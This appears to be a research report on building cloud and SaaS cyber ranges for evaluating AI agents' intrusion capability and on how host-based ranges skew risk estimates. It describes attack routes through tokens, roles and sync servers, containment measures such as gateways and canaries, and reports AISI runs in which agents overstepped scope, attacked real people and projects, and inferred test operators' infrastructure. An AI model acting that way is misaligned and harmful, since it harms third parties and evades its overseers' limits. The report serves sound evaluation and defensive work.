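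LocalStack emulates AWS on the tester's own computer. By default, it accepts every request without authentication, according to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Enforcement*. A tester who forgot to change this setting would in effect make every agent an administrator. AWSim, another AWS emulator, by default accepts policies without evaluating them, according to AWSim's *IAM Policy Enforcement*.

Even with the checks switched on, the imitation may not enforce permissions correctly for the operations that matter most in a cloud intrusion. LocalStack's *IAM Coverage* lists 52 operations for which the company has tested permission checks, and it has recorded a refusal for 33 of them. The 52 don't include attaching a policy, creating an access key for an identity or assuming a role, which made up most of what the token intruder did in Tolland's AWS accounts. LocalStack supports all operations in principle,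 so these checks may work, but a tester would have to confirm that first.

Many AWS policies apply only under certain conditions, such as a request from the office network or a sign-in with a second factor. LocalStack lists support for only one such condition, on the resource a request comes from. It also doesn't support policies that trust an outside identity provider, so Tolland's engineers couldn't reach their roles through single sign-on as they do in AWS. LocalStack doesn't state what happens when a policy uses an unsupported condition. The emulator might ignore the condition and let an agent in where AWS would have stopped it, or refuse the request and block a route that would work in AWS.

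Smaller differences can also help or hinder an agent. When LocalStack refuses a request, it gives the denied action and the policy responsible. This is a useful hint, so a tester should check that AWS gives it for the same request. AWS also has a policy simulator for checking what an identity may do before trying it. According to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Simulator*, the emulator supports only one of the simulator's functions, so an agent that tried another would get an error and might realise that it was not in AWS.

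In LocalStack's worked example, the emulator's log records the time, operation and result of each request, but includes the user only for refused requests. A defender at Tolland would also need the caller's address to spot a stolen key, though the tester could record the address separately. Delays in applying policy changes are harder to imitate, because an emulator on one computer can probably apply a change at once, whereas a provider has to pass it to many data centres.

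Most SaaS products have no downloadable emulator, so the builder has to write a mock service. A mock customer database, for example, needs records, users, scopes, tokens and an export log. The builder can isolate the mock completely and keep it unchanged for years. But it reproduces only the permissions and mistakes the builder thought of, whereas AISI's agents found an unplanned route through a real platform. An unplanned route through a mock is a bug in the mock, so an agent that exploits it hasn't shown that it could do the same to the real product, such as Salesforce.

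| | Real account | Emulator | Mock service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Correct | Partly imitated, and possibly off by default | Only what the builder wrote |
| Timing | Real delays | Probably too fast | Too fast unless the builder adds delays |
| Logs | Real | May lack details a defender needs | Only what the builder records |
| Changes over time | Outside the tester's control | Only when the tester updates it | Only when the tester changes it |
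| Isolation from the internet | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |

A range can combine real accounts, mocks and emulators. Real accounts make most sense for the cloud control plane and the identity provider, because much of the skill lies in understanding their permissions. The supplier in a token theft has to be a mock, since no real supplier would hand over its customers' tokens. Emulators are good for cheap trial runs. A tester could also run the same scenario on LocalStack and in a real account, then compare the scores to see how much the emulator distorts the results.

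### Services that change between tests

After the Storm-0501 intrusion, Microsoft restricted what synchronisation accounts can do in Entra ID, so a builder who copied that group's route into a real tenant might find it closed. If one model completed the range in March and a newer model failed in October, the cause could be a change by Microsoft rather than a less capable model. Snowflake and Vercel also strengthened their defaults after thefts. A provider can also make an attack easier, for example by adding a service with weak default permissions.

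The tester can't freeze the provider's software but can find out whether a change matters. Before each batch of runs, a script should carry out every planned route from start to finish, and the batch should wait if the script fails. The tester should also rerun an older model alongside each new one. If the older model's score falls, the range has probably become harder.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this year's testing incidents, argues that every evaluation should leave a record of which version ran, how it was configured, and who approved it. In a cloud range, this record should include a copy of all policies, grants and settings on the day of the run. It may be the only way to explain an odd result later, because the tester can't go back to last year's Entra ID the way they could reinstall last year's Windows Server.

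### Ten runs that reached real people

An agent can't use a real control plane without some access to the public internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) shows why testers have to restrict that access. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

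Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates may not apply to other tests, because AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't specifically told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

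The agents used a connection that AISI had given them and didn't have to break out of the test environment. A cloud range has to provide a connection too. The first of these actions took place on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have blocked the actions as they happened.

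A test without planned internet access can also reach real systems. OpenAI describes a separate test, run by Irregular, that was meant to be isolated from the internet. According to SC Media's commentary, the connection was open, and a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. The model treated the real site as part of the exercise and exploited it. A range for Tolland should therefore use only domain names that the testers own.

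AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed its test design, and was resuming most of the paused evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Keeping a cloud range apart from other customers

An allow-list names the destinations an agent may reach and blocks everything else. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended strict allow-lists in October 2026, along with a monitored gateway for all permitted traffic.

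An allow-list of addresses isn't enough for a cloud range, because AWS's customers share the same public addresses. An agent that can reach Tolland's storage can also reach any storage that another customer has left open, and it can use any stranger's key it finds. The gateway therefore has to check which account or tenant each request concerns. Cloud providers already offer such controls to companies that want to stop employees from copying data into private accounts.

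The testers also need protection from outsiders. Tolland's range would contain deliberately weak accounts on the public internet, and criminals already use AI agents to search for leaked keys. A rule covering the whole cloud organisation should block any request that doesn't come through the gateway, so that Tolland's own policies can stay as permissive as the scenario requires.

That organisation should be used only for the test, have no connection to the testers' real accounts, and have its own names and certificates. In an earlier experiment, AISI blocked an agent's access to outside networks, except for internal connections to language models, and asked it to find out about its surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure, partly from clues in domain names and certificates. An agent can use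 such clues to recognise that it is in a test, and also to attack the people running it.

AWS lets the owner of an organisation limit all the accounts in it with service control policies. According to LocalStack's guide to policy enforcement, an account's administrator cannot override these limits by granting permissions inside the account. The testers could use such a policy to forbid expensive servers, unneeded services and changes to the log account. An agent that became administrator of Tolland's web shop still couldn't do any of these things.

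This protection keeps the account that sets the limits out of the agent's reach, so the range can't test whether an agent could take over a company's entire AWS organisation, as Skyhawk claims its tool did. To test that, the testers would have to put the account in the range and rely on the gateway and on limits set outside AWS.

A budget alert comes only after the agent has spent the money, so it is safer to block the agent from creating costly resources. The testers should also block AI services unless the scenario needs them, because the agencies warn specifically about ways for an agent to run AI models without monitoring.

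The agencies also recommend a plan for shutting agents down, including when monitoring fails. They suggest placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when used, where an agent would find them only after going out of bounds. A canary inside the gateway can reveal an agent that is starting to go out of bounds before it reaches anyone real.

### What a customer may attack

AWS lets customers run penetration tests against or from resources in their own accounts without asking for approval. They may not test anything outside their accounts, or the AWS services themselves. An agent is therefore allowed to exploit a badly written policy in Tolland's web-shop account, but not to look for a flaw in the AWS software that evaluates the policy. Customers must contact AWS immediately if they find a security problem in one of its services, so the testers need a rule for stopping the run if an agent finds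 one.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* limits the permission to a list of services. Amazon Connect, the call-centre service, isn't on the list, and AWS doesn't support any customer penetration tests of it. A builder who wanted a company phone line in the range to test voice phishing would have to use something else.

AWS has a request form for exercises that go beyond a penetration test, including exercises with attacking and defending teams, capture-the-flag events, simulated phishing and malware tests. A full range for Tolland could include all of these, so its builders should submit the form even if a simpler test with one agent and one stolen key wouldn't require it. AWS also wants at least 14 business days' notice of network stress tests that exceed its limits. An agent has no reason to send that much traffic, and the gateway can cap it.

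Consent from AWS covers only AWS, and Microsoft, Google, Okta and Salesforce each set their own terms. The testers should get every company whose service they rent to confirm in writing whether an automated agent may attack the testers' own tenant, whether simulated phishing counts as phishing, and whom to call if the company suspends the tenant during a run.

If testers export invented records from their own SaaS tenant, using a token they issued themselves, it looks like normal use of the product, though the provider's fraud detection may still flag it. But attacking the provider's sign-in servers or another customer's tenant is an attack on the provider. For example, the Storm-0558 intrusion requires Microsoft's own signing key, so testers can't reproduce it in a real Microsoft tenant. They would need a mock identity provider with a key that the agent can steal.

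### Resetting accounts and simulating staff

After a run, a tester can reset a host-based range by restoring a saved copy of each machine, but can't restore an identity tenant this way. An agent may have added keys, roles, OAuth grants or a trusted identity provider to the tenant, and changing every password wouldn't remove them.

Creating new accounts for each run and deleting them afterwards is safer, and follows the agencies' advice to use single-use infrastructure where possible. If creating a new tenant for every run is impractical, a script can delete and recreate all the users, applications and grants in an existing one. The tester should then compare a full export of the tenant with the original and start the next run only when they match. Some leftovers, such as deleted encryption keys in Azure, remain after this reset.

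Anything an agent leaves outside the range can also affect the results of later runs. In the AISI incident, an agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them. Those runs weren't independent, so a success in one of them is weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone. Blocking access to the public internet prevents this problem and also protects other people.

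Many cloud intrusions also depend on a person who approves a sign-in, agrees to a consent page or resets a colleague's second factor. A simple script can handle approvals. For example, the clerk's simulated phone might accept a sign-in request only if she had started to sign in during the past minute. A conversation needs a language model, which may answer the same message differently between runs. To limit this variation, the model can write the replies while a fixed rule determines whether the request is granted. Tolland's help desk, for example, might reset a second factor only for a caller who gives the right employee number and manager's name.

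The results will depend heavily on how gullible the builder makes the simulated staff. Reporting separate scores for a careful and a careless clerk would be better than choosing one level of gullibility and treating it as typical. The agent's instructions should name the simulated people it may contact, so it has no reason to look for real ones.

### A hybrid range for Tolland Pumps

Tolland's range can leave out some of the 20 servers and 30 applications, as long as it has enough of each kind of system for an intruder to reach the same data through company machines, online services, or both. The data is a list of 5,000 invented customers. The planning database in the factory holds one copy, and a nightly job saves another in the AWS backup account. Each copy contains a few customers that don't appear in the other, so the testers can tell which copy an agent took.

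The range has these components:

- six virtual machines in an Active Directory domain: two office PCs, a domain controller, a file server, the planning-database server and a synchronisation server
- a real Entra ID tenant with 60 invented employees
- a real AWS organisation with separate accounts for the web shop, the backups and the logs, plus the owner's account, and with the log account and the owner's account out of the agent's reach
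- a mock customer database, and a mock company that makes the website chat tool and holds refresh tokens for Tolland and two other invented customers
- a gateway that checks all traffic, and a collection server to which the agent has to send the list.

Scripts should also make the invented employees read mail, open records and deploy code during working hours. Without this activity, every request in the logs would come from the agent, and a defender would find the agent at once.

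An agent can reach the list in three ways:

1. **Network route.** The agent starts on the clerk's PC, finds an administrator's credentials in the domain, and copies the list from the planning database.
2. **Token route.** The agent starts with an ordinary account on the chat-tool company's server. It finds Tolland's refresh token, reads the support cases, and uses the AWS key in one of them to become an administrator and enter the backup account.
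3. **Hybrid route.** The agent starts on the clerk's PC, takes over the synchronisation server, gains control of an engineer's cloud identity, and uses the engineer's AWS role to reach the backup account.

In some runs the testers would close two of the routes to measure one skill at a time, and in others they would leave all the routes open to see which one the agent chose. An agent that always attacked the Windows servers, even when a usable cloud key was available, might have learned that habit from host-based tests.

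Testers should be able to switch defences on and off. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much defences can matter.

 

An attacking agent ran on the same networks with and without AI defenders, and its success was measured by the flags or hosts it captured. In two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 hosts, the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100% to zero against the most effective defence. Those sessions lasted only an hour, so an attacker with more time might have done better. In a more complex company network, the attacker took 45% fewer hosts and progressed at a third of the speed.

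Tolland's range would have five defensive settings:

| Setting | Route it affects | Harder way that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Security software on company machines | Network, hybrid | Use ordinary administration tools |
| Second factor for every privileged account | Hybrid | Take over a session that an engineer has already opened |
| Customer database accepts the chat tool's token only from the chat company's addresses | Token | Send the queries from the chat company's own server |
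| Build script can't attach administrator policies | Token | Change code that runs with a more powerful role |
| A responder who acts on alerts after a fixed delay | All | Finish quickly or avoid causing alerts |

The last column matters because a defence that closed the only route would guarantee a score of zero and might make the agent more dangerous. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Testers should check whether any route remains with all five settings on. The agent should be free to end a run by reporting that it found no permitted way in, and that should count as the right answer if every route is closed.

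A responder can do harm too. In one of the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a smaller model acting as defender locked itself out and failed to replace stolen credentials. The attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender. At Tolland, a responder who revoked the wrong key could shut down the web shop, so the range should also record whether the shop keeps working. A scripted responder makes runs easier to compare, and testers could try an AI responder separately.

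### Reading success from permissions, data and logs

A marker file on a captured machine would record only part of the network and hybrid routes. Testers can instead compare all identities, policies and grants before and after a run, check which data left its storage, and read the audit logs to see which credential made each request.

| What the agent did | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Used Tolland's refresh token | The customer database's log shows queries made with it |
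| Used the AWS key from the support case | CloudTrail shows requests made with it |
| Became an administrator | The before-and-after comparison shows a changed policy, and CloudTrail shows which identity changed it |
| Reached the backup | A storage-access record shows that it read the list |
| Stole the list | Customers who appear in only one copy arrive at the collection server |
| Kept its access | Its requests still work after a scripted clean-up |
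| Avoided notice | The alert log gives the time of the first alert, if there was one |
| Stayed within its instructions | Nobody used the other two customers' tokens |

Stealing the list should count as success even if the agent never became an administrator, because it may find a shorter route that the builders missed. The other results show how it got there, or where it stopped. The last result uses the other two customers' tokens as canaries. These tokens work, but the agent's instructions cover only Tolland, so an agent that uses them has gone out of scope without harming a real person.

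The testers need full logs for scoring, but Tolland's fictional defenders should see only the logs Tolland has switched on, since a careless company might not have enabled every optional one. The range should send the full logs to the separate log account, and scoring has to wait until the last of them arrive.

The three routes may differ in difficulty, which would make a simple comparison of success rates misleading. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to estimate the difference. Test designers break the scenario into steps and give each step separate scores for finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering information, deceiving people and staying hidden. A score below 4 is within a human newcomer's reach, while 9 or more requires top security researchers. Planning gets one score for the whole scenario, which can add up to two points.

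If a step needs two skills with scores *a* and *b*, its combined score is ln(e^*a* + e^*b* − 1), which is a little higher than the harder skill's score. For example, if the designers score finding the build script's dangerous permission at 4.0 and staying hidden at 3.0, a step that needs both scores 4.3.

An increase of 0.3 seems small compared with the defenders' effect in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, where some success rates fell from 100% to zero. The designers would have to give staying hidden a much higher score to reflect such a strong defence. Misusing a permission also fits the categories poorly. Irregular defines vulnerability research as finding vulnerabilities in code, but the build script's policy contains no faulty code, so the designers would probably have to score the step as information gathering. The scores can still help identify which step stops an agent, but they are the designers'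 judgements, checked by colleagues, rather than measurements.

### A human baseline and repeated runs

The testers could get that measurement by asking ten professionals, five who specialise in Windows networks and five in cloud security, to attempt the range with the same tools, starting points and time limit as the agents. If the Windows specialists finish the network route about as fast as the cloud specialists finish the token route, the routes are roughly equal in difficulty for people with the right training. A model that completed only the network route would then have a real weakness in the cloud. If the cloud specialists also failed the token route, the testers should first check for a mistake in the range.

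The token and hybrid routes end in the same backup account, so someone who has completed one knows part of the other. Each person's first attempt is therefore the most informative, and the testers should assign first routes at random. People can also explain why they tried something or gave up, which would show what the automatic scoring misses.

Agents need to be tested repeatedly because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Twelve successes in 40 runs give the same average but narrow the range to about 17% to 47%. Ten runs can therefore distinguish an agent that almost always succeeds from one that almost never does, but they can't reliably show whether a defence helped.

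Testing each route with no defences, with each relevant setting alone, and with all the settings together takes 14 configurations, or 140 runs per model at ten runs each. AISI's comparison of two ranges used 122 runs for seven models. With a smaller budget, the testers would learn more from 40 runs of each route with the defences off and a few well-chosen comparisons than from a few runs of every configuration. They should also do the runs for all the configurations in a mixed, random order over several days, so that if Microsoft or AWS changed a service halfway through, the change would affect every configuration and not just those left until last.

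## Does their absence make estimates of AI intrusion capability too high or too low?

A host-based range can make an AI agent look either more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose an agent takes over Windows networks in 30% of attempts. That score understates the threat to companies that use cloud accounts and SaaS applications if the agent succeeds against those more often, and overstates it if the agent succeeds less often. None of the published tests compares the same agents on a company network and a cloud account of similar difficulty, so the direction of the error has to be inferred from how the two kinds of intrusion differ and whether an intruder needs one or both.

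### From a test network to real companies

In December 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It has three Active Directory forests (groups of domains), a separate workstation for administrators, and security software on its machines. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent starts on an attack machine with network access but no domain credentials, and has to obtain the password hash of an administrator in the research domain.

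OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two Astra models tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. A mistake in the router's configuration also helped them by letting them reach internal services directly.

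Results from the Zero Energy range are strong evidence about hardened Windows networks but not about cloud accounts, because the range has no cloud identity provider. AISI notes that a network run entirely on company premises "is unusual today". The range also had no security staff, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines.

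AISI words its conclusions as minimum claims. It described Claude Mythos Preview as "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that, after Zero Energy, AISI wrote that the Astra models' capabilities probably exceed what it had shown. AISI also says its estimates of how long a task a model can complete apply to tasks similar to those in its own test suite. The absence of cloud systems from the ranges doesn't undermine claims of this kind, because a model that takes over a network without them has still shown it can do at least that much.

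The NCSC's Peter Haigh went further, calling it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. He based this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, which a range can't measure. That share could be small, so the claim could be true however well the models perform against cloud services. A claim about the typical UK company would need evidence about cloud services too. Haigh also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

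Developers use results like these to classify models. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, reports that the agents' behaviour supports OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The missing cloud tests don't weaken this finding, because a model can reach such a threshold by attacking Windows networks alone. They would matter a great deal if a developer used the same range to show that a model fell short of the threshold.

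Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, base the conclusions of *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) on capture-the-flag challenges. When RAND had earlier given the same challenges to people working with 2025 chatbots, those people almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers conclude that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

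That conclusion is close to what the study tested, but the study's title is broader. The Drift thieves didn't exploit an unpatched flaw in Salesforce, and a novice using Claude Code would still have needed a supplier's tokens to repeat the theft. Sperisen and colleagues also note that tests which measure only attacks leave out the help AI gives defenders.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, makes the much broader claim that a leading model can "execute the full cyber kill chain against a real network". The attack lifecycle it describes ends when the attacker achieves an objective, "typically domain compromise and control". An agent that stole every record from a Salesforce tenant wouldn't normally reach that end point. Readers could easily take "full" to cover every kind of intrusion, when it means every stage of one kind.

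### Risk models built on test scores

Some researchers try to calculate real-world risk from test scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that this takes extra work because a capability score is a proxy for a hazard and often doesn't reflect how attackers behave or where people use the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims for statements that a score above some level gives, say, 90% confidence in a conclusion about risk.

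In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an attack AI makes faster or easier. They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attacks, and identified the stages that took attackers the most time or skill. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model at the time, on 50 private challenges related to those stages. It solved 11, and the researchers judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

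The seven attacks are phishing, malware, denial of service, traffic interception, SQL injection, attacks on unknown flaws, and cross-site scripting. They don't include theft through a stolen OAuth token, though the techniques covered by the challenges include the use of valid accounts. The real attempts included automating data theft from compromised Gmail accounts, so attackers were already asking AI for help with SaaS theft. The finding about Gemini is therefore better evidence about software exploits than about SaaS theft.

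SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has built a more detailed set of models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divide each attack into as many as 14 tactics from MITRE's catalogue, such as initial access and lateral movement. They assume the attacker must succeed at every tactic included, so they multiply the chances of completing each one to get the attack's chance of success. Experts look at the hardest task an AI can solve on a benchmark and estimate how likely an attacker with that AI would be to complete each tactic, given success at the one before. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates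 Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this for a single step of one attack.

Small errors in the success rate for each tactic compound when the rates are multiplied together. An attacker who succeeds at each of five tactics 80% of the time completes the attack 33% of the time. If the true rate for each tactic is 70%, the attacker completes the attack 17% of the time, about half as often.

The benchmarks behind these estimates are Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders rewards. But MITRE's tactics also apply to the cloud. Lateral movement, for example, could mean entering another Windows server or assuming a role in another AWS account. If an AI is much better at one than the other, a single estimate based on software flaws will hide the difference. The gap in the tests then becomes part of an expert's judgement,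 and readers can't see it in the final figure.

One of the nine scenarios begins with purchased credentials, as the Snowflake thefts did. In the model's estimates, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the number of these attacks but not each attack's chance of success. This makes sense if success depends mostly on having the password and AI mainly lets a thief try more tenants.

However, the estimates for that scenario came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitating experts. Murray and colleagues used this method for every scenario except ransomware against small companies, which nine people assessed. The simulated experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which artificially lowered some results. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

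### Why the estimates may be too low

Most actions in a cloud account are documented requests that have the same form in every customer's account. AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce publish instructions for using their interfaces, and language models have probably trained on many of these instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini often failed because it used the wrong options or invented parameters, and good documentation should reduce such mistakes.

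The argument that documentation makes cloud systems easier for agents to attack is weak by itself. Windows commands are documented too, and knowing how to make a request doesn't help an agent find the one permission it needs. Wiz's tests also weaken the argument, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on APIs than on cloud accounts.

A better argument is that a valid credential, such as a working token, can let an intruder skip the hardest part of an attack, which is exploiting a vulnerability. Of the four skills that Rodriguez and colleagues measured, Gemini did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, succeeding on 6.25% of challenges, compared with 40% for avoiding detection and related skills. The Astra models typically spent many hours on difficult research to enter the protected parts of Zero Energy, while agents running ARTEX once stole data from a Microsoft tenant in about five minutes.

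The intruder still has to get the credential, and it may not give access to much. But host-based ranges also give the agent initial access, usually inside the network. A fair comparison would give each agent something that intruders actually obtain, such as control of the clerk's PC at Tolland or an AWS key from a support case. If the key has broad permissions, the agent that receives it probably has the shorter task.

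Attackers can also choose the easiest way in. A range that contains only Tolland's factory network forces the agent to attack Windows, even if the company's backups are open to anyone with an old key. A real intruder who knew about both would go after the backups instead. But many intruders don't know which route is easier, and some have only one. A criminal who has bought a VPN password may never learn that a token for the same company is on sale elsewhere. Companies also tend to close the routes that attackers use most, as Snowflake's customers had to do after the thefts.

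Success per victim is only one of the four quantities in Murray and colleagues' equation. Suppose, hypothetically, that one agent attacks 10 company networks and succeeds 30% of the time, while another tries stolen tokens on 700 tenants and succeeds 2% of the time. The first has three victims and the second has 14, so the second could rank as less capable on a range even though it does more damage. Few intruders hold 700 tokens, so this argument applies mainly to thefts from suppliers and to large collections of stolen passwords.

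### Why they may be too high

Cloud services often require a second factor and restrict who may sign in from where, and ranges with no cloud identity provider can't test how agents handle these controls. An agent that can take over a Windows domain might then fail at a cloud sign-in page, as Storm-0501 did at first. But that group eventually found a way around the controls, and the Drift thieves never had to sign in as a user. These controls protect well against an intruder with a password but much less well against one with a live token.

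Providers also keep central logs that an intruder can't easily delete, so an agent that tries every possible way in may do well on an unmonitored range but get caught in a real account. Logs help only if someone reads them in time, though, and only one of the two monitoring systems in AISI's cloud exercise detected the agent.

Part of this error is unrelated to the cloud. Zero Energy had no security team, so its results may also overstate how well the models would do against a defended Windows network.

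Many cloud intrusions also require the attacker to deceive someone. AISI's ranges start inside the network, so an agent can complete a range without persuading an employee to approve a sign-in. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent could carry out a whole intrusion from outside, though they may still show what it can do once inside. Mathur writes that AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network.

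Risk models don't solve this problem. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for deception, yet their simulated experts gave phishing the largest increase in risk from current AI. That is a reason to test deception directly, although not every intrusion requires it. The Drift thieves didn't need to deceive anyone at the customers whose data they took.

A company or its supplier can sometimes end a cloud intrusion by revoking one token. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which would give a cloud defender plenty of time to revoke a key. But someone has to notice and act first, which took 12 days in the Drift thefts and hours in OpenAI's own cloud. Revocation is therefore a serious obstacle to a slow agent but will usually come too late to stop a theft that takes five minutes.

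The arguments that estimates are too high and that they are too low mostly concern intruders with different starting points. A host-based score is probably too low for an agent that already holds a token with broad permissions, because that agent avoids the exploit, the sign-in page and the phone call to the help desk. An agent that has only a list of employees' names faces most of these obstacles, so for that agent the score is probably too high.

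### One route, both routes or either

Suppose that 45% of intrusion routes run only through company machines, where an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and that the other 55% run through systems nobody has tested. The two shares are invented. If *c* is the agent's success rate on the untested routes, its overall success rate is:

0.45 × 0.30 + 0.55 × *c*

The total success rate is 13.5% if the agent always fails on the untested routes and 68.5% if it always succeeds. The gap of 55 percentage points equals the untested share, so more runs of the host-based test wouldn't narrow it.

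Some knowledge of the untested routes narrows the estimate considerably. If *c* is between 10% and 60% (also invented figures), the agent's overall success rate is between 19% and 46.5%. Using the range score of 30% for all intrusions could then give an estimate up to 11 points too high or 16.5 points too low. The estimate would be right only if *c* were also 30%.

The bounds also depend on the untested share. The incident reports suggest that about 10% to 35% of investigated cases include a step that a host-based range can't represent. With an untested share of 35%, the widest bounds are 19.5% and 54.5%. These bounds are only a rough guide, because some of those cases were hybrid intrusions, which the formula can't represent.

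The formula assumes that each intruder has one route and can't switch. Murray and colleagues label a set of techniques CHOICE when an attacker can attempt only one of them. They use AND when the attacker needs all of them, and OR when any one is enough and the attacker can try each. The same labels can apply to whole routes, and the formula's assumption corresponds to CHOICE.

This example uses a host success rate of 30% and an invented cloud success rate of 40%, and assumes for now that the two results are independent. An intruder who, like Storm-0501, must succeed both on company machines and in the cloud would do so 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). At Tolland, an intruder who can get the customer list from either place would succeed 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12). The host score of 30% is two and a half times the true figure in the first case and about half the true figure in the second.

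The direction of these errors doesn't depend on the invented 40%. If an intruder has to get through both the host and the cloud, the success rate can't be higher than for the host part alone. If either route is enough, the rate can't be lower than for the host route alone, unless trying the cloud makes the host route less likely to work.

Independence is unlikely in practice, because a company that is careless with its servers is probably careless with its cloud accounts too. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful, with these invented success rates:

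| Companies | Host route | Cloud route | Needs both | Either will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 70% | 35% | 85% |
| Careful | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 18% | 52% |

Each route's average chance of success is the same as before, but the chance of completing both has risen from 12% to 18%, and the chance of completing at least one has fallen from 58% to 52%. An intruder who has taken over a company's machines is more likely to be inside a careless company, so their chance of completing the cloud route is 60% (18 divided by 30) rather than 40%. This is why Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance that each tactic succeeds given success at the previous one.

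Defenders who detect an attempt on one route can also close the other. Suppose the intruder tries the factory network first, and a failed attempt alerts Tolland half the time. If Tolland then closes the cloud route, the intruder's chance of getting the list falls from 58% to 44%. The intruder would avoid some of that drop by trying a quiet cloud theft first.

As models get better at host-based ranges, their success rate in the cloud matters more for hybrid intrusions. If an agent takes over company machines nearly every time, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, its chance of completing a hybrid intrusion is roughly its chance of completing the cloud part, so further improvements on Windows would barely change the estimate.

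### The margin of error from ten attempts

The calculations so far treat the host success rate of 30% as exact. Three successes in ten attempts, Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60% under the Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample. (A more cautious method gives the 7% to 65% mentioned in connection with Tolland's range.)

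With the invented shares of 45% and 55%, this uncertainty widens the bounds on the overall success rate from 13.5% and 68.5% to about 5% and 82%. If the success rate on untested routes is between 10% and 60%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. More attempts would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to the untested routes.

The Wilson interval also accounts only for variation between repeated attempts at the same cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives an interval of about 76% to 100% for its true success rate there. All 12 runs took place on one network, with the same unintended opening in the router, so as evidence about companies in general they are closer to one observation than to twelve.

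### What an evaluator can claim

An evaluator can report a success on a host-based range as a minimum capability, along with the test conditions. For example, the evaluator could reasonably say that Mythos Preview took over a small, undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts, starting with network access and using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and could expect similar results on similar networks. The evaluator shouldn't treat the 30% as the share of companies the model could break into, because the range doesn't show how many companies have networks like that or what the model would do in their cloud accounts.

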